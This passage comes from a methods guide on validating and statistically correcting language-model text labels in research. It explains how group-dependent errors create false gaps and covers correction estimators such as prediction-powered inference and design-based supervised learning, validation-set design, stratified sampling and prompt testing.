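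Hansen acknowledges that the test misses opposite biases that cancel out, as when a model swaps positive and negative both when it labels texts and when it writes them. She considers this highly unlikely, and for simple sentiment it surely is. But a model that misreads a construct makes matching errors without any coincidence, because it relies on the same working definition to label texts and to write them. Using a different model to write the texts would help only if it didn't share the misreading.

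The method also can't check a label if the model refuses to write examples of it. A model may recognise hate speech well but refuse to write any, so the method may be unavailable for some of the labels that platforms most need to check.

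## What happens to a study's conclusions when the labels are wrong?

Researchers usually use the labels to estimate how common something is, compare groups or test a hypothesis. Whether wrong labels change the answer depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether they are spread evenly across the groups being compared.

### A gap that isn't there

Suppose a researcher uses a model to compare how much hate speech two groups receive, and 20 percent of the posts about each group are actually hateful. The model never flags a harmless post, but its recall is 0.95 for group A and 0.867 for group B. This 8.3-point difference matches Hy4's excess miss rate for women in Wang and Song's identity-swap audit. The model therefore flags 0.95 × 20 = 19.0 percent of the posts about group A and 0.867 × 20 = 17.3 percent of those about group B.

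With 20,000 posts per group, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance from sample to sample, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.190 \times 0.810}{20{,}000} + \frac{0.173 \times 0.827}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.0039$$

or 0.39 points. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if it is about two standard errors or more from zero.

| Posts per group | Measured gap, in points | 95% interval | Gap in standard errors | True gap |
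|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.7 | −0.7 to 4.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.4 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 200,000 | 1.7 | 1.4 to 1.9 | 13.6 | 0 |

A researcher with 2,000 posts per group would correctly report no clear difference, but one with 200,000 would report a precise difference that is wrong. More data reduces sampling error, but the model still misses the same share of the posts about group B. Its accuracy would not raise concern, because it labels about 98 percent of all the posts correctly.

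If the error rates were the same in both groups, the model could not create a gap. The measured gap would then be

$$\text{measured gap} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \text{true gap}$$

If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.9 for each group, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 8 points, and a true gap of zero would still appear as zero. Error rates that differ between groups can create a false gap or reverse a real one. If 21 percent of the posts about group B were hateful, the model would flag 18.2 percent of all posts about group B, and that group would still seem to receive less hate speech than group A.

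A check of the overall rate can miss this problem. If two groups are the same size, a model that overstates one group's rate by two percentage points and understates the other's by two gets the overall rate right but the gap between the groups wrong by four points. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states the general condition for regressions, which relate an outcome to other variables, that errors in the labelled outcome must be uncorrelated with those variables. Different models make different errors, so the choice of model affects how the results are biased.

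Such errors can depend on the structure of a conversation as well as the identity of a group. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that language models' labels made online discussions seem to escalate because of comments that addressed someone as "you". This bias appeared on every forum studied but not in conversations with chatbots.

### Correcting a rate

If a researcher knows a model's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra can recover the true rate. The share of texts that a model flags, p, consists of the true cases it catches and the other texts it wrongly flags. If θ is the true rate, then

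$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which its inventors published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models in the same way:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

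For group B, this is 0.1734 / 0.867, or 20 percent, and for group A it is 0.19 / 0.95, also 20 percent. The false gap disappears only because the formula uses each group's own recall. A researcher who measured recall on a mixed sample and used the average of 0.9085 for both groups would get 19.1 percent for group B and 20.9 percent for group A, which widens the false gap to 1.8 points.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, the model caught 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and correctly rejected 91 of the 94 others (a specificity of 0.968). If it flagged 10 percent of a larger set, the corrected rate would be 8.1 percent. If it flagged less than 3.2 percent, the formula would give a negative number, which the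 researchers set to zero. They note that the correction assumes the same sensitivity and specificity across all 65,704 pairs in their full set.

The formula works badly for models that barely separate the classes, because its denominator is close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply. For a model that answers yes to everything, the denominator is exactly zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which a model checking the work of AI agents flagged nothing. The true rate could have been zero, or it could have been high and the model missed every case. Only human labels can distinguish these two possibilities.

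### How often do conclusions change?

Baumann and colleagues measured how often errors like these change a study's findings. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

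For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with the human labels and another with a model's labels, and compared the conclusions at the usual 5 percent significance level. A false positive is a difference that is significant with the model's labels but not with the human labels, and a missed effect is the reverse. A reversed effect is significant with both but in opposite directions. The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels show no effect and one for those where they do.

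| Source of labels | Overall risk | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

Larger models had a lower overall risk of wrong conclusions because they missed and reversed fewer effects, but size made no consistent difference to false positives. The 70B Llama model produced as many as the 1B one. Random labels produced far fewer false positives than any of the 18 models, because random errors fall about equally on both sides of a comparison. Baumann and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' errors are systematic.

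Even when models found the right effect, their estimates of its size were off by an average of 41 to 77 percent, depending on the model. GPT-4o's estimates were within 10 percent of the true size for only 2.7 percent of the effects it correctly identified.

The overall risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from about 5 percent for detecting humour to over 65 percent, for some models, on tasks such as political ideology and framing. On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 of 93 (weighted by class size) still led to wrong conclusions for half the hypotheses. Results near the significance threshold were the clearest warning sign, with false positives approaching 70 percent.

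Baumann and colleagues found that agreement among human annotators did not predict the risk of a wrong conclusion, but their test was weak. They had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, so most tasks with an agreement score had a perfect one, and the scores varied little. The result is therefore weak evidence against Pangakis and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 did badly on tasks with low agreement.

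Dallas Card's blog post *Language Model Hacking* raises other objections. The human labels are imperfect, so some conclusions counted as wrong may be right. About half of the hypotheses came from artificial splits, such as whether a text contains a certain word, and the word itself might affect the model's label. Card also doubts that many of the apparently null effects are truly zero, since most social variables are at least weakly associated. He would have preferred more focus on random splits of the data, where any association is due to chance. These objections make 31 percent an uncertain estimate of how often published studies go wrong, but they don't undermine the finding that different models and prompts, applied to the same texts, support different conclusions.

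A dishonest researcher could exploit this variation. By trying all the models and prompts, they could have produced a false positive for 94 percent of the hypotheses with no effect and reversed 68 percent of the real effects. Even with only the seven best models, false positives were possible for 70 percent of the hypotheses with no effect. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to their models and prompts in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that they commit to the next model to be released, which they can't have tried yet.

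### Do newer models fix this?

Baumann and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, all of which newer models have replaced. In November 2026, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran a similar test on three datasets with models that included GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 (*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research with Large Language Models*).

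One dataset contained about 2,900 tweets by American legislators and was used to test whether one party was more uncivil. The human labels gave Republicans a slightly lower rate of incivility. All ten combinations of model and prompt gave Republicans a higher rate, and eight of these differences were statistically significant. The results were better on the other two datasets. GPT-5.5 closely matched the human result for a trend in political threats, though some other models overstated or understated it, and the best models matched the human result on negative campaign advertisements. Three datasets are too few to estimate an overall error rate, but they show that newer models can still reverse a finding.

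In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three frontier models rate how exposed workers' tasks are to AI, a measure economists use to study AI's effect on jobs. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. When the researchers used the ratings to estimate AI's effects, the results depended on the model. The size of the estimate for individuals varied 2.4-fold, and the estimate for counties ranged from significantly negative to insignificantly positive.

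### Why a validation sample is necessary

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, explain why researchers can't solve this by picking a good model. They start from the measurement that the researcher would make if time and money were no object, usually by reading every text. Call this label V, the model's label V̂, and the error e = V̂ − V. In a linear regression on any variable W, such as group membership, the slopes add up:

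$$\text{slope of } \hat{V} \text{ on } W = \text{slope of } V \text{ on } W + \text{slope of } e \text{ on } W$$

In the hate speech example, the measured gap of 1.66 points is the sum of a true gap of zero and a gap of 1.66 points caused by the model's errors. A perfect model would produce the same measured gap if the true gap were 1.66 points. The researcher sees only the measured gap, and labelling more texts with the model makes that figure more precise without showing how much of it is error.

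Researchers could often justify assumptions about an older statistical tool's errors by looking at how the tool worked. Ludwig and colleagues argue that this is impossible for language models, which have billions of parameters and often secret training data. Benchmarks don't help either, because a model can do well on one task and fail at a similar one. In an example Ludwig and colleagues cite, a model could reliably compute (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31.

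Ludwig and colleagues treat the model as a black box and measure its errors on a validation sample, a small set of texts that people have also labelled. The researcher uses this sample to estimate the error gap, then subtracts it. This works whatever model produced the labels, so the argument should still hold as models improve. They also show that the corrected estimate is often more precise than one from the validation sample alone, so the model's labels add information even though they are biased.

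### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea by adding the model's average error back to its estimate. For group B, it could work as follows:

1. The model labels 20,000 posts and flags 17.3 percent.
2. Annotators label another 1,000 posts, chosen at random from the same source, and find 204 hateful ones.
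3. The model labels the same 1,000 posts and flags 177, so it falls short by 27 posts, or 2.7 percentage points.
4. The researcher adds the shortfall to the estimate from the large set: 17.3 + 2.7 = 20.0 percent.

The human labels alone would give an estimate of 20.4 percent, because the 1,000 posts happened to include slightly too many hateful ones. The model also flagged a higher share of posts in that sample than in the large set, so comparing the two rates corrects much of this sampling error. The standard error falls from 1.26 points with human labels alone to about 0.57.

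The general formula includes a weight, λ, that sets how much the estimate relies on the model. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes it, with L texts that have human labels Z, U further texts without them, and model labels g,

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{U} \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} g + \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\text{labelled}} (Z - \lambda g)$$

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased. With λ at 1, it matches the steps above, and with λ at 0 it ignores the model. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the value to use when estimating an average:

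$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{U}{U + L} \times \frac{\text{Cov}(Z, g)}{\text{Var}(g)}$$

The covariance measures how closely the human and model labels vary together. In the example, λ is about 0.92. If the model's labels were unrelated to the human ones, λ would be close to zero, so the estimate should be no less precise than one based on the human labels alone, provided both samples are reasonably large.

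With 20,000 model labels and 1,000 human labels for each group, a researcher would detect a true gap of two points almost four times in five. With the human labels alone, the researcher would detect it about one time in five.

### Design-based supervised learning

Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead builds a corrected label for every text. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, describe the steps:

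1. The model labels every text.
2. The researcher draws a random sample for annotators to label, and records π, each text's chance of being in the sample.
3. The researcher trains a simple statistical model to predict the human label from the language model's label and the study's other variables. It makes its prediction, ĝ, only for texts that it did not train on.
4. Every text gets a corrected label, ỹ. For texts outside the sample, ỹ is the prediction. For texts in the sample, it is

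$$\tilde{y} = \hat{g} + \frac{1}{\pi}(y - \hat{g})$$

5. The researcher runs the planned regression with ỹ in place of the label.

Suppose each post has a 5 percent chance of being in the sample, and the prediction for a post the model didn't flag is 0.03. Among these unflagged posts, a hateful post in the sample gets 0.03 + 20 × 0.97 = 19.43, a harmless one gets −0.57, and posts outside the sample get 0.03. A hateful post therefore has a 5 percent chance of getting 19.43 and a 95 percent chance of getting 0.03, which averages to its true label of 1. The average for a harmless post is 0, which is also correct.

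This holds even if the predictions are poor, as long as the researcher knows each text's chance of selection and that chance is never zero. The correction is not valid if the researcher gives annotators only the most recent or the easiest texts. PPI also needs a random sample, and the next section explains how to draw one. Free software does the calculations for both methods, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists packages for R and Python.

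### Do the corrections help?

Baumann and colleagues also tested DSL and a related method, confidence-driven inference, which sends annotators more of the texts that the model has probably mislabelled. Mixing human and model labels without a correction produced false positives for at least 30 percent of the hypotheses with no effect. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to about the intended 5 percent with only 100 human labels, and DSL also reduced it. But the corrections increased the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the lowest overall risk, about 20 percent.

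Card argues that wider intervals should not count against correction. Uncorrected labels give narrow intervals because the calculation treats them as perfect, and a narrow interval around the wrong answer has no value. He would instead compare corrections with the human labels alone, which they should beat in theory. He was surprised that DSL did slightly worse than human labels alone, and he suspects that a few cases may have distorted the average. He also cites Yang and colleagues, who found that DSL needs about 800 to 1,000 human labels before it helps in most studies.

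Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues got more favourable results. They compared the methods on four datasets with labels from BERT, DeepSeek V3, Phi-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and measured how far each estimate was from the result of a regression that used human labels for every text. PPI's average error was always smaller than that of the human sample alone, and DSL's was usually smaller still. But on a misinformation dataset, DSL did worse than both, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They used at least 200 human labels because the corrections were unstable with fewer.

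The quality of the model's labels probably explains much of this disagreement. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera give a break-even rule for DSL, under which the corrected interval is narrower than the one from human labels alone only if the model's average squared error per text is smaller than the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. When the labels are yes or no, the average squared error is the share of wrong labels. In the hate speech example, that share is 0.027 for group B and the unexplained variance is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, so the model helps a great deal.

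On the legislators' tweets, GPT-5.5-mini without worked examples mislabelled 48 percent of the texts. That is a mean squared error of 0.48, while the variance of a yes-or-no label can't exceed 0.25. DSL still brought the estimate from the model's labels close to the human result. But when annotators labelled 10 percent of the tweets, the confidence interval was 0.46 wide, compared with 0.25 for those human labels alone. Even the best model and prompt gave an interval of 0.30, so a researcher would have got a more precise estimate by ignoring the models' labels.

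PPI uses a weight, λ, to reduce the influence of a poor model, so its estimate should rarely be much worse than one based on the human labels alone, although it may be no better.

Other recent work supports the main claim for these corrections, that they produce valid intervals, though not necessarily narrow ones. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends PPI to experiments and tests the extension on repeated samples from a large trial of unconditional cash payments. On average, its 95 percent intervals contained the full trial's result 94.7 percent of the time. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping a model's probability for every possible label, rather than only its top choice, can affect how efficient the corrected estimates are.

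It is harder to say how many human labels a study needs. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests that experts typically label 5 to 10 percent of the texts, but precision depends mainly on the number of human labels, not the percentage. Ten percent of the legislators' tweets is fewer than 300 labels, while 10 percent of a million posts is 100,000, far more than most studies need.

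### Combining several models

A researcher who corrects one model's labels still has to choose the model, and on the tweets the worst model gave an interval about 50 percent wider than the best. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore propose combining three open models, Gemma, Llama and Mistral. They fit a regression on texts with human labels to predict the human label from the three models' labels. The regression then gives every other text a probability, which DSL uses in place of a single model's label.

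This method uses the human labels to determine how much weight each model gets, so a model that is often wrong on the task has little influence. A majority vote would count it as much as the others.

On the tweets, the combination's interval was 23 percent narrower than the best single model's when annotators had labelled 10 percent of the texts, and 15 percent narrower when they had labelled half. The gains on the other two datasets were smaller. The combination removed the risk of choosing a bad model, but on the tweets its interval was only about as narrow as the one from the human labels alone, so the model labels still added no precision.

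As with majority votes, shared errors limit the gain. On average, two language models both mislabelled 52 percent of the tweets that at least one of them got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the overlap would have been 13 percent. RoBERTa, which the researchers fine-tuned on human labels, shared fewer errors with the language models, with an overlap of 24 percent. There were 298 tweets that all five of the best language model set-ups mislabelled, and RoBERTa labelled 182 of them correctly.

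RoBERTa also gave the narrowest corrected intervals. The average language model needed human labels for 18.8 percent of the texts to produce an interval as narrow as RoBERTa's with 10 percent. That comparison favours RoBERTa, because it had trained on about nine-tenths of all the human labels, far more than the 10 percent used for the correction. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend the combination of open models for researchers who can label only a small sample, and a fine-tuned classifier with a DSL correction for those who have many texts and can label enough of them to train it.

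## How is a model validated before its labels are used?

A researcher who plans to correct a model's estimates needs human labels anyway. If people label some texts before the main run, the researcher can also use those labels to choose a model and prompt and to check whether any combination is good enough. But a model's score is misleading if the researcher has already used the same texts to improve it.

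1. Write the codebook.
2. Have at least two people label a sample of the texts, and measure their agreement.
3. Split the labelled texts into a validation set and a held-out test set.
4. Run several models on the validation set with the same plain prompt.
5. Try examples and other prompt changes on the best one or two models.
6. Freeze the codebook, prompt, model version and settings.
7. Score the frozen set-up once on the test set.
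8. Check each class, each subgroup and the constructs most easily confused with the target.
9. Report the set-up and the results, including the weak ones.
10. Repeat the check when the model or the data changes.

McLaren and colleagues put the choice of model before the choice of prompt because the model mattered more in their tests, where models differed by more than 15 points of macro-F1. They advise researchers to first rule out models that don't fit their computer, budget or timetable.

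### The codebook and the human labels

A model's validation score is meaningful only once the researcher has chosen a codebook, because codebooks can define the same construct differently. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four codebooks that define "protest." One requires "a large number" of people and counts riots and strikes. Another requires only three people but excludes strikes and violence by protesters. A model that labels a dockworkers' strike as a protest is therefore right under the first codebook and wrong under the second.

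Few researchers write a good definition on the first try. Törnberg recommends having people and the model label the same small set of texts. The researcher then examines the disagreements, revises the codebook and prompt, and repeats the process with new texts. Sometimes the model's interpretation will be better, but he warns researchers against letting its output redefine the concept.

Törnberg also thinks the model usually needs its own version of the instructions. McLaren and colleagues prefer to give the model the annotators' codebook unchanged, because this makes the comparison fair and gives the researcher fewer chances to tune the wording. Separate wording is probably harmless if both versions include and exclude the same cases. If they don't, some of the model's apparent errors will come from differences between the two sets of rules.

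To draw the sample, the researcher should number every text in the collection, select texts with a random number generator, and record each text's chance of selection. Desai and colleagues recommend training the annotators, collecting several labels per text, measuring agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, and discussing disagreements. The researcher should calculate agreement from the labels annotators gave independently, before any discussion. If agreement is low, the researcher should revisit the codebook.

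### Why the test set has to stay untouched

Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026) followed most of this procedure with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*. Their hardest construct was "negative core beliefs", broad negative judgments that people make about themselves or others. The texts came from writing exercises by young women with a mental health diagnosis. The researchers split about 800 texts into three roughly equal parts. They used the first to choose prompts and worked examples, the second to compare techniques, and the third only for the final score.

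A researcher who puts examples in the prompt needs this three-way split because an example can't also be a test item. Anglin and colleagues also kept each participant's texts in the same part. Otherwise, a prompt tuned on one woman's writing could have scored unfairly well on her other texts.

The best score on the validation set is too high on average, because it reflects luck as well as accuracy. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80 percent and make independent mistakes on 300 items. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.3 points, and the best of the ten will score about 83.5 percent on average. Real models share errors, which makes the effect smaller. Anglin and colleagues chose each of their best prompts from 50 candidates and saw no consistent drop when they applied them to new texts. But a researcher can't know in advance how much of a lead is luck, and scoring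 the chosen model on the test set avoids this bias because the test set wasn't used to choose it.

### How many labelled items?

The margin of error for recall depends on the number of true cases in the sample, not on the number of texts. For a recall of r measured on n true cases, the 95 percent margin is approximately

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

| True cases | Margin for a recall of 0.80, in points | Random texts needed at a 10% base rate |
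|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | 250 |
| 50 | 11 | 500 |
| 100 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 2,000 |

At a base rate of 10 percent, a random sample of 500 posts contains only about 50 true cases. If the model catches 40 of them, its true recall could plausibly be from 69 to 91 percent. Törnberg's practical minimum of 20 to 30 items per category is enough to show that a model fails badly, but not to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one.

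The formula assumes that the texts are independent, but real samples often carry a little less information than that assumption implies. Anglin and colleagues' test set had 69 texts with negative core beliefs, and the final prompt found 84 percent of them. The formula gives an interval of 75 to 93 percent. Anglin and colleagues reported a slightly wider interval, 72 to 93 percent, because they accounted for many participants having written more than one text.

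There is no standard number of items for validation. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a formula for studies that combine human and model ratings, but it requires a pilot study to estimate how well the model predicts the human ratings. For validation alone, the researcher can decide what margin the study can tolerate and use the table to find how many items that requires.

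### Sampling a rare class

If 1 percent of texts are true cases, a researcher would have to label about 20,000 random texts to find 200 of them. Stratified sampling reduces this work. The researcher sorts the collection into groups, draws a random sample from each, and labels a larger share of the groups likely to contain more true cases. The results then need reweighting, because each text from a thinly sampled group represents more texts than one from a heavily sampled group.

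Suppose a collection has 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are hateful, and a model flags 1,000 posts, 800 of them correctly. Its precision and recall are both 80 percent. Annotators label a sample of 250 flagged and 250 unflagged posts, and find 200 hateful posts among the flagged and six among the unflagged. Within the sample, recall appears to be 200/206, or 97 percent. But each flagged post in the sample represents four posts in the collection, and each unflagged post represents 36. With those weights, the model caught 800 hateful posts and missed about 216, so its estimated recall is 79 percent.

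This design measures precision well, with a margin of error of 5 points instead of 11. It measures recall less well than a random sample of the same size, with a margin of about 13 points, because the estimate depends on six posts that each count 36 times.

A better design separates the doubtful unflagged posts from the clearly harmless ones. A cheap model's rating from 0 to 10 can do this.

| Group | Posts in collection | Posts labelled | Hateful posts found | Weight | Estimated hateful posts |
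|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| Not flagged, rating above 0 | 1,500 | 150 | 18 | 10 | 180 |
| Not flagged, rating of 0 | 7,500 | 250 | 1 | 30 | 30 |

The estimated recall is 800/1,010, or 79 percent, with a margin of error of about 8 points. A random sample would have needed about 1,000 labels to estimate recall as precisely. Without the weights, the researcher would estimate the base rate at 20 percent (99 of 500) instead of 10 percent.

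Accuracy needs the same treatment. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the stratified estimate and its variance, where W is each group's share of the collection:

$$\hat{A} = \sum_k W_k \hat{A}_k, \qquad V(\hat{A}) = \sum_k W_k^2 \, V(\hat{A}_k)$$

In the example, the weighted accuracy is 95.9 percent and the unweighted accuracy is 92.2 percent. In the second formula, large groups and mixed groups contribute most of the uncertainty, so they need the most labels. A group that is almost entirely harmless needs few labels for its size.

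*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a poor sorting model makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people still decide every label. In a simulation for *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), researchers drew 60 items from each of ten score bands and repeated the draw 1,000 times. The spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 under random sampling.

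Researchers who choose texts deliberately, without known probabilities of selection, can't reweight their results and can make only narrower claims. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations, the team chose responses to include enough rare cases and found that the model agreed with one human annotator on 92.4 percent of the labels. The team states that this rate describes the chosen sample, not the accuracy of the labels in general.

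### Is one model really better than another?

Two models scored on the same texts are easier to compare than two models scored on different ones. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the texts that exactly one model got right. If b is the number that only the first model got right and c the number that only the second did, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

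A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. If model A is right on 328 of 400 texts (82 percent) and model B on 312 (78 percent), the significance of the four-point lead depends on how many texts only one of the models gets right.

| | Only A right (b) | Only B right (c) | χ² | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models make similar errors | 36 | 20 | 4.6 | A is probably better |
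| Models make different errors | 66 | 50 | 2.2 | Could be chance |

If the models differ as often as in the first row and A's true lead is four points, a study needs about 680 texts for an 80 percent chance of detecting that lead. If the true lead is two points, it needs about 2,700 texts. Most validation sets are much smaller, so researchers will often have to treat the top few models as tied.

The test compares accuracy, so it can miss differences in performance on a rare class. It compares recall if the researcher applies it only to the true cases. The paired bootstrap described earlier is better for comparing macro-F1.

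### What prompting can and cannot mend

After choosing a model, researchers usually add labelled examples to the prompt, which makes it few-shot instead of zero-shot. In McLaren and colleagues' tests, examples raised DeepSeek R1's macro-F1 from 39 to 68 on the task of judging how near or distant a speech makes climate impacts seem. But averaged over the four tasks, examples lowered the scores of the two strongest zero-shot models, GPT OSS by about four points and Qwen 3 by about three.

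Part of DeepSeek's gain from examples may have come from following the answer format more closely rather than applying the construct more accurately. Without examples, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 wrote much longer replies than the other models, which McLaren and colleagues take as a sign that these two were the least likely to follow the required format. Examples show a model the format, although they didn't help Qwen 3 on average. Counting invalid replies with and without examples would test this explanation.

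Assigning the model a role had erratic effects. Llama 3.1's score on the climate task fell from 57 to 23 when the prompt described the model as an expert political scientist. Telling it to reason step by step raised the same score to 64. Averaged over the models, neither technique changed scores much.

Adding information from the codebook to the prompt is more likely to help. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, tested every combination of three additions: label descriptions, notes on tricky cases and worked examples. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both already old models, classified titles of US congressional bills into 21 policy topics and survey answers as emotional or neutral. The first addition, whichever it was, generally improved accuracy the most. Later additions helped little, and some lowered accuracy.

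One of their notes addresses an error that a prompt can fix. Their codebook classifies abortion bills under civil rights, but the models often put them under health. A sentence stating the rule gives the models information they could not have guessed. Another note, written for the survey answers, is riskier because it encouraged the models to match the researchers' expectation of how common emotional answers were. If a study aims to measure how common they are, such a note puts part of the answer into the prompt.

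Gunes and colleagues also varied the number of texts in each prompt. For the bills, some larger batch was more accurate than one text at a time in more than half of the configurations, although GPT-4o's accuracy fell clearly at 1,000 texts per prompt. Batch size is therefore another setting to test and freeze.

Prompt wording matters most for difficult constructs. Anglin and colleagues wrote several versions of each part of their codebook (context, task, definition and rules) and combined them at random into 50 prompts per construct. For negative core beliefs, GPT-5.4's F1 on new texts was 0.55 with the prompt that had scored worst in the first round and 0.83 with the one that had scored best. For gratitude in Reddit posts, the scores were 0.77 and 0.87. A researcher who wrote only one reasonable prompt could have gotten any score in these ranges.

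Most of these changes moved the model's threshold. One rule told the model that negative statements about particular individuals, or about "some people", don't count as core beliefs. On average, prompts with this rule had 0.11 higher precision and 0.13 lower recall. Anglin and colleagues tested 71 components across the three constructs, and only three raised both precision and recall, each by 0.01. Prompt selection therefore worked mainly by balancing false positives against false negatives.

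Good examples raised a bad prompt's score from 0.55 to 0.81 but added only 0.03 on average to the best prompts. Many random sets of examples made the results worse. The direction of the change can also be hard to foresee. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a test in which a model labelled comments as appealing to authority 96 percent more often than human coders did. After researchers added worked examples, it did so 38 percent less often than the coders.

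### The final score and the checks behind it

Freezing means that the researcher saves the codebook, the exact prompt, the model version, the settings and the program that turns replies into labels, and changes none of them after seeing the test results. If the test score is disappointing, the researcher can still improve the prompt, but the next final score needs newly labelled texts. The researcher can also fix the planned changes in advance. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) developed their codebook revisions on one sample and scored them on another, with a target of about 100 documents per class. They added the second half of the scoring sample later to make the scores more precise, and did not use results from either half to change the wording.

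If the test texts are a random sample of the collection, the same labels can later serve to correct the study's estimates.

A single overall score is not enough to validate a model. In Anglin and colleagues' final test, accuracy was 92 percent for all three constructs, but precision was 0.95 for gratitude and 0.77 for positive meaning-making, which means describing some growth or benefit from a bad experience. Nearly a quarter of the texts the model labeled as meaning-making did not contain it.

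Reading the errors helps explain an F1 score. The researchers examined 15 random disagreements between the model and the human coders for each construct. For meaning-making, the model had accepted brief remarks, such as a writer's comment that she could get through anything, while the human coders required a more substantial rethinking of the experience. For gratitude, the human coders were less strict than the model and had counted a birthday greeting. F1 doesn't show either pattern, and the second suggests an error in the gold labels.

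Comparing a model's recall across subgroups takes far more labels than most studies collect. In the hate speech example from the previous section, the model's recall was 0.95 for one group and 0.867 for the other, which was enough to create a false gap. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need about 185 true cases per group, or about 1,850 random posts per group at a base rate of 10 percent. Testing with sentences that differ only in the group they mention, like those that Wang and Song used, takes fewer labels because each sentence serves as its own comparison.

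Testing whether a model confuses similar constructs also requires texts chosen for that purpose. Desai and colleagues give the example of labelling whether survey answers express worry about neighbourhood safety. A researcher could collect answers that are negative about the neighbourhood for other reasons, such as noise or rent, and count how many the model labels as safety concerns. If it labels most of them that way, it is measuring dissatisfaction. These hard cases belong in a separate set with its own score, because including them in the main sample would distort the estimate of the model's performance on the whole collection.

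McLaren and colleagues want every study to report the following:

- the model's name, version and number of parameters
- any compression
- the full prompt
- the sampling settings
- the number of examples and how the researcher chose them
- the hardware
- the time and energy used

Desai and colleagues would also have researchers report how they turned replies into labels. Readers also need to know what happened to refusals, how well the annotators agreed, and the margin of error for each score.

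Validation applies only to the version of the model that was tested. A researcher can detect an unannounced update by periodically rerunning the frozen prompt on the labelled texts. Gunes and colleagues got varying answers to identical prompts even at a temperature of zero, so some labels will change without an update, and the researcher should compare any changes with the ordinary variation between runs. New data is harder to check, because if the study moves to another platform, period or language, only a new sample of labelled texts can show whether the old scores still hold.

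### Could the model replace an annotator?

An F1 of 0.75 might be excellent for a contested construct but poor for a simple one. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the model with individual human annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and, in many cases, only 50 to 100 texts.

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each text, check whether the model or that annotator agrees more with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
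3. Calculate how often the model did at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator did at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's figure is higher than the annotator's figure minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the model.
5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

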